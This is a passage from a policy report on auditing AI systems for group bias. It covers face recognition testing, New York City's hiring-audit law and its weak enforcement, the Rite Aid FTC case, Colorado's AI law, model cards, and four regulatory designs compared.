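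NIST also tests algorithms rather than the organizations that use them. Its search photographs come from application offices with good lighting and a dedicated camera, whereas a shop or the police may have only a blurred frame from a security video. Police can also treat a match as proof. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. An accuracy table would not have prevented that arrest if the police were willing to ignore the video.

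### New York City's hiring audits

New York City went further than public testing by making publication mandatory. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit every year, post a summary on their websites, and tell applicants about the tool.

For a tool that selects applicants, the audit reports the selection rate for each sex, each race group, and each combination of the two. It also reports each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but US enforcement agencies have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb, called the four-fifths rule, for deciding when a difference deserves investigation.

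Few employers seem to have published audits or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, and each initially decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it didn't apply to them.

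Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Several auditors told researchers about clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers published mainly favourable audits.

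Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But the law allows an auditor to use test data when an employer has too little real data, and one auditor gave imaginary applicants randomly generated scores. Random scores favour no group except by chance, so the audits that used them can't show how a tool treats real people.

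Missing data caused more trouble, because the sex or race of some applicants was unknown in 83% of the audits. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants haven't stated their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool had rejected, its selection rate for women would be 40/150, or 27%. If it had selected them all, the rate would be 90/150, or 60%. The impact ratio for women could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. Assuming that all the missing applicants belong to one group is extreme, but even when they spread them across groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8.

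### Why a selection rate is not accuracy

Even a complete audit under Local Law 144 leaves out whether the tool picks the right people. In this example, a program screens two groups with equally many capable applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Able to do the job | 50 | 50 |
| Selected | 40 | 40 |
| Selected and able to do the job | 36 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 40% |

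The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But in Group B the program does no better than picking people at random, since a random 40 would also include about 20 capable applicants. Capable applicants in Group B are much less likely to get an interview than those in Group A.

A program that makes no errors can also fail the four-fifths rule. If 60 people in one group and 45 in another of the same size can do the job, a program that selects exactly those people has an impact ratio of 0.75, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Selection rates are useful for finding decisions that may need examining under discrimination law, but they can't replace error rates.

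Error rates are hard to obtain in hiring because an employer never learns how well the rejected applicants would have done. Managers appraise the people it does hire, and they may share the tool's biases. Testing a skin cancer program against dermatologists' opinions raises the same problem, but a biopsy can check those opinions, and hiring has no equivalent test. An auditor can still detect some bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a name or another sign of the applicant's group.

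### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called this system "ineffective" in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department's staff had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same 32.

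The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that the department had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division for complex investigations, with algorithmic decisions among its priorities. Compliance may therefore improve.

So far, though, the law compares poorly with the FDA's 2013 recommendation on oximeters. Manufacturers could legally ignore the recommendation, yet nearly all the later files that the FDA reviewed specified categories of skin pigmentation. The comparison isn't exact, because many of the New York employers may have had no duty to publish, and naming categories of participants is easier than reporting results. But oximeter manufacturers had to send the FDA a file before they could sell anything, so the agency knew whom to check, while New York has no such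 list of employers.

A city could create one cheaply by requiring every large employer to report its hiring software each year and either submit an audit or explain why the law doesn't apply. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. They also want old audits to stay online, because some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address.

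### Penalties after harm

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against unfair practices even where no AI-specific rule exists. Its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the clearest example involving error rates that differed between groups. Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more common in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas.

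The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had neither tested the system's accuracy before using it nor asked its suppliers whether they had. In December 2023 the company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for security. To use such a system afterwards, it would have to test whether errors varied with characteristics such as race and sex.

That duty to test by group is real, but it came only after years of false accusations and bound one company, which closed its last stores in 2025. Other shops could learn from the case that failing to test is risky, although the FTC set no sample size or acceptable gap between groups for them to meet. Enforcement after harm also depends on someone noticing a pattern. A customer wrongly stopped by a guard at least knows that something happened, but a rejected job applicant usually gets no sign that software was involved.

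### Colorado's law and the federal challenge

Colorado's new AI law should give rejected applicants that sign. The state passed a broader law to prevent algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but it never took effect. Colorado repealed and replaced it in May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers software that materially influences important decisions about a person in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and healthcare.

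A Taiwanese news summary, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), lists the main duties under Colorado's new AI law. Developers must tell the organizations that use their software its intended uses, known limits and types of training data. Those organizations must notify people before using the software and explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

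None of these duties requires developers to measure performance by group. A developer that knows its program works poorly for some people would probably have to disclose that as a known limit, but one that never checked would have nothing to disclose. Explanations of individual decisions can't reveal unequal error rates either, just as a doctor can't spot them in a single case.

Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. The attorney general's office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce replied that this statement is not binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules.

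Litigation may also delay the law. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the 2024 version in April 2026, and Mills (2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended (*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*).

The federal government has tried to limit state rules more generally. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. His order criticized Colorado's 2024 law by name. A bill to override state rules was stalled in committee in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026). Until Congress acts or a court rules otherwise, companies have reason to plan for Colorado's January date.

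### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models already publish documents that could include results by group. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the model card partly for this purpose, asking developers to state a model's intended use and report its performance separately for relevant groups and combinations of groups. One of the paper's sample cards, for a smile detector, gives error rates by age and sex.

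The leading labs now publish much longer documents, often called system cards, that mostly cover a model's abilities and dangers. Two cards from 2025 included some results related to social groups. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reported scores on an exam translated into more than a dozen languages. Both that card and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 reported results on BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes. A typical question describes two people, such as an old man and a young one, and asks which of them is bad with computers. If the description doesn't contain the answer, the model should respond that it can't tell.

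BBQ tests how a model treats people it reads about, but it doesn't measure whether the model works equally well for the people who use it. The translated exam comes closer because its questions are the same in every language, so a lower score in Yoruba than in Spanish can't come from harder material. But a professional translation is tidier than most people's messages, and one score per language doesn't show differences between dialects. A developer could extend the method by asking speakers of different dialects to write the same request in their own words and checking whether the answers are equally correct.

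Language and dialect are practical places to start because they are visible in the text. A developer usually doesn't know a user's race or age, and collecting that information from hundreds of millions of people would create new dangers.

The larger obstacle is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use, which is why the general chatbot failed the first question in the test of fit. One company might use the model to rank job applicants while another uses it to write advertisements, and a developer can't test every use its customers will invent.

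A regulator could instead require the report from whoever deploys the AI for a particular use. Once a company decides to use the AI to rank job applicants, the task, the possible errors and the affected groups are much clearer. Most uses, such as writing advertisements, would need no report.

Employers in New York could exempt themselves from the law by how they described their own decisions. Colorado risks repeating this problem because its rules do not yet say how much a program must affect a decision to "materially influence" it. A fixed list of covered uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding on loans, would leave less room for argument.

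Deployers also often can't examine how the software they rent works or tell when the developer changes it. The law could require the developer to let deployers run tests, to keep the tested version available for a stated time, and to announce changes.

Many deployers, such as small clinics, see too few people from some groups to measure how well the AI works for them. New York lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, but Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often couldn't tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted it. The supplier could run one large test for each listed use, and each deployer could publish that result next to its own raw counts.

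### Four designs compared

The options differ mainly in who does the measuring and what happens after a bad result.

| Design | Who measures | Who sees the result | What follows failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before sale, as for medical devices | The manufacturer, and the regulator checks | The regulator, and the public if the rules require it | The product can't go on sale |
| Public test, as at NIST | An independent body, on its own data | Everyone | Bad publicity, and perhaps lost sales |
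| Published audit, as in New York | An auditor whom the employer pays | Anyone who can find it | No direct penalty for a bad result, but a risk of discrimination claims |
| Purchasing condition | The seller, the buyer or an independent body | The buyer, and the public if the contract says so | The seller loses the contract |

A licence is the strongest of the four, but it needs a defined product and use, so it would suit face recognition for police better than a general-purpose model. It also requires a law and an agency with the staff to review applications, and for most AI neither exists.

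The public test produces the most trustworthy measurements, because the tester has no stake in the result and developers can't practise on the images. But nobody has to take part or act on the results. A state can fix both problems through its own purchasing rules, without regulating private companies. If its police forces could buy only software that NIST had tested in the past year, with a false match rate below a stated limit in every group, developers would have to submit current versions to sell to them.

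Private buyers are less likely to demand subgroup results. A hospital has good reason to want an oximeter that works on all its patients, but a shop loses little when its face recognition system wrongly flags a stranger, and an employer may never notice the capable people its software rejects. Rite Aid could have asked its suppliers for accuracy figures but, according to the FTC, didn't. Where errors mainly harm people other than the buyer, the law has to require subgroup testing, as New York tried to do.

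A published audit can work in those cases if the employer doesn't control every step. The enforcing agency could assign the auditor from an approved list, receive the results directly and publish them itself, so an employer could no longer pay for an audit and then withhold results it disliked.
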